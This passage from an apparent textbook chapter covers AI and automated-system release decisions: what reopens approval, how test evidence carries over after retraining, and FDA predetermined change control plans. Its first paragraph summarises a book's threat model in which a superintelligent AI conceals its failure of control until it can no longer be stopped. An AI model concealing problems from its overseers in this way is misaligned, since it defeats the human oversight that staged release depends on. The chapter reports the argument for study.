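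Barrett and colleagues also sketched how their method would apply to the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues in part that humanity could not learn from its first failure to control a superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide the problem until everyone was dead. Readers may doubt that an AI would behave this way, but if it did, a staged release would offer no protection, because the first visible failure would come too late for anyone to stop it.

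### What reopens the decision

A release decision depends on the claims in the assurance case, so engineers have to reconsider it when any of those claims may no longer be true. It helps to list in advance the events that would reopen the decision and to give the approval an expiry date. RobotCorp's claim, for example, covers three months and a specific configuration of the model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any part of that configuration changes, the agent can still propose code, but the company can't merge it into a product until the new configuration has passed the tests.

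That rule works only if the customer knows about the change. A company that uses a model on a supplier's servers may notice nothing when the supplier replaces the model or alters the instructions and filters around it. The help-desk company could ask for a contract that includes a fixed version and written notice of any changes to the model or its setup. It could also give the model the same 200 questions every night. If the model normally gets 90 percent right, its score can easily vary by up to 4 points from one night to the next by chance. A drop to 80 percent would therefore be a clear warning, but a drop to 88 percent would not. The test would miss a change that affects only subjects the questions don't cover.

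The surroundings can change while the system stays the same. For the truck, the engineers could monitor how often people kneel, how bright the aisles are, and how often the scanner stops the truck. If people kneel more often during a stocktake, the engineers might keep the trucks out of the aisles where people are counting stock.

An incident should reopen the decision even if the system still has the higher calculated value. Suppose the truck passes its first stage and then hits someone in the following year. The probability that its detector is bad rises from 0.45 percent to about 27 percent, but design B is still worth more than design A, at about 52 against 40. However, under the engineers' model, the probability of one collision in that year was only about 0.3 percent, so the model itself may be wrong. The scanner may have a blind spot that nobody included, for example, and the figure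 of 52 would then be unreliable. Until they know why both sensors failed, the engineers should run the truck in scanner-only mode at most, and stop it completely if the scanner may be at fault.

While engineers correct a system in service, they can sometimes withdraw it from only part of its operating domain. Waymo paused only its freeway service while it fixed the problem with construction sites. The truck's engineers could likewise stop using it in the loading bay if low sun there caused trouble. They would first have to check that the problem was confined to the bay, since a detector that fails in low sun might also fail under a bright lamp in an aisle.

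### How much old evidence carries over

After a change, engineers rarely have to start over, but they can't assume that all the old evidence still applies. An assurance case helps because it connects each piece of evidence to a claim.

| Change to the truck | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New brakes | Detector and scanner trials | Stopping distance and the monitor's threshold |
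| Retrained detector | Brake tests and the scanner's interlock | The detector's failure rate, and the scanner's success with people the new detector misses |
| Higher speed | The detector's accuracy on single pictures | Stopping distance, the monitor's threshold and failures per encounter |
| Another warehouse | Brake tests and checks of the monitor's code | The mix of encounters, the light and the blind corners |

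The effect of retraining the detector is easy to underestimate. Even if the scanner is unchanged, the new detector may miss different people, and the scanner might be worse at catching them.

Engineers can carry over some evidence about the detector itself by comparing versions on the same recorded encounters. The new version can fail either where the old one failed or where the old one succeeded, so

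new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of new failures where the old version succeeded.

Suppose staged trials put an upper bound of 0.001 on the old version's rate of failing to stop in time. The engineers replay 10,000 recorded encounters and find none in which the old version stopped in time and the new one would not have. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of such failures is below 0.0003, so the new version's bound is 0.0013. Each bound has 95 percent confidence, so their sum has at least 90 percent. A computer could replay the recordings overnight, while staging another 10,000 encounters would have taken 100 days.

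The result is slightly above the 0.001 that the truck's assurance case requires. If the engineers had staged about 4,300 encounters without a failure instead of 2,995, the old bound would have been 0.0007 and the new version would have passed. A team that expects to update its component should therefore collect more evidence than the first release needs.

Once the old version brakes, the recording shows only what a braking truck would see, so the engineers have to count the new version as failing if it hasn't reported the person by the time the braking starts. They should also compare every update with the version they originally tested. If they compare each update only with the one before it, ten updates could each add 0.0003 and together raise the bound to 0.004.

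### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows manufacturers to get certain updates approved before they make them. Significant changes to a device normally require a new application. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers avoid this if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts for devices that use AI:

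- a description of the planned changes and the performance they should achieve
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria for acceptance fixed in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks.

The plan can cover both manual updates and models that keep learning automatically. Releasing a new version that fails the agreed criteria would deviate from the plan, and the FDA could take legal action. A change that the plan doesn't describe must follow the ordinary rules, which may require a new application. The FDA also recommends telling users that the plan exists and how updates affect the device's performance.

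The 2024 guidance also has a safeguard against gradual drift. Manufacturers can get some devices cleared by showing they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that earlier device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the earlier one as the FDA reviewed it, before any changes made under the plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition, keeps the same three-part plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that manufacturers with such a plan can update a device without a new application for each covered change.

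This saves time without letting manufacturers skip the tests, but it depends heavily on the quality of the protocol. The FDA reviews the plan once, not each update made under it. If the test data contain nobody with a rare condition, every update could pass while performance for those patients gets worse. Manufacturers also have to foresee the changes, which is hard when another company supplies the model and may replace it with one of a different design.

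The truck's engineers could write a similar plan for retraining the detector with pictures of new clothing. They would commit to replaying 10,000 recorded encounters, staging 299 encounters with people the new detector misses, and running one truck for 5,000 encounters before updating the others. The plan would not cover a detector from a new supplier, a higher speed or a second warehouse, so the warehouse would have to make the release decision again for any of these changes.
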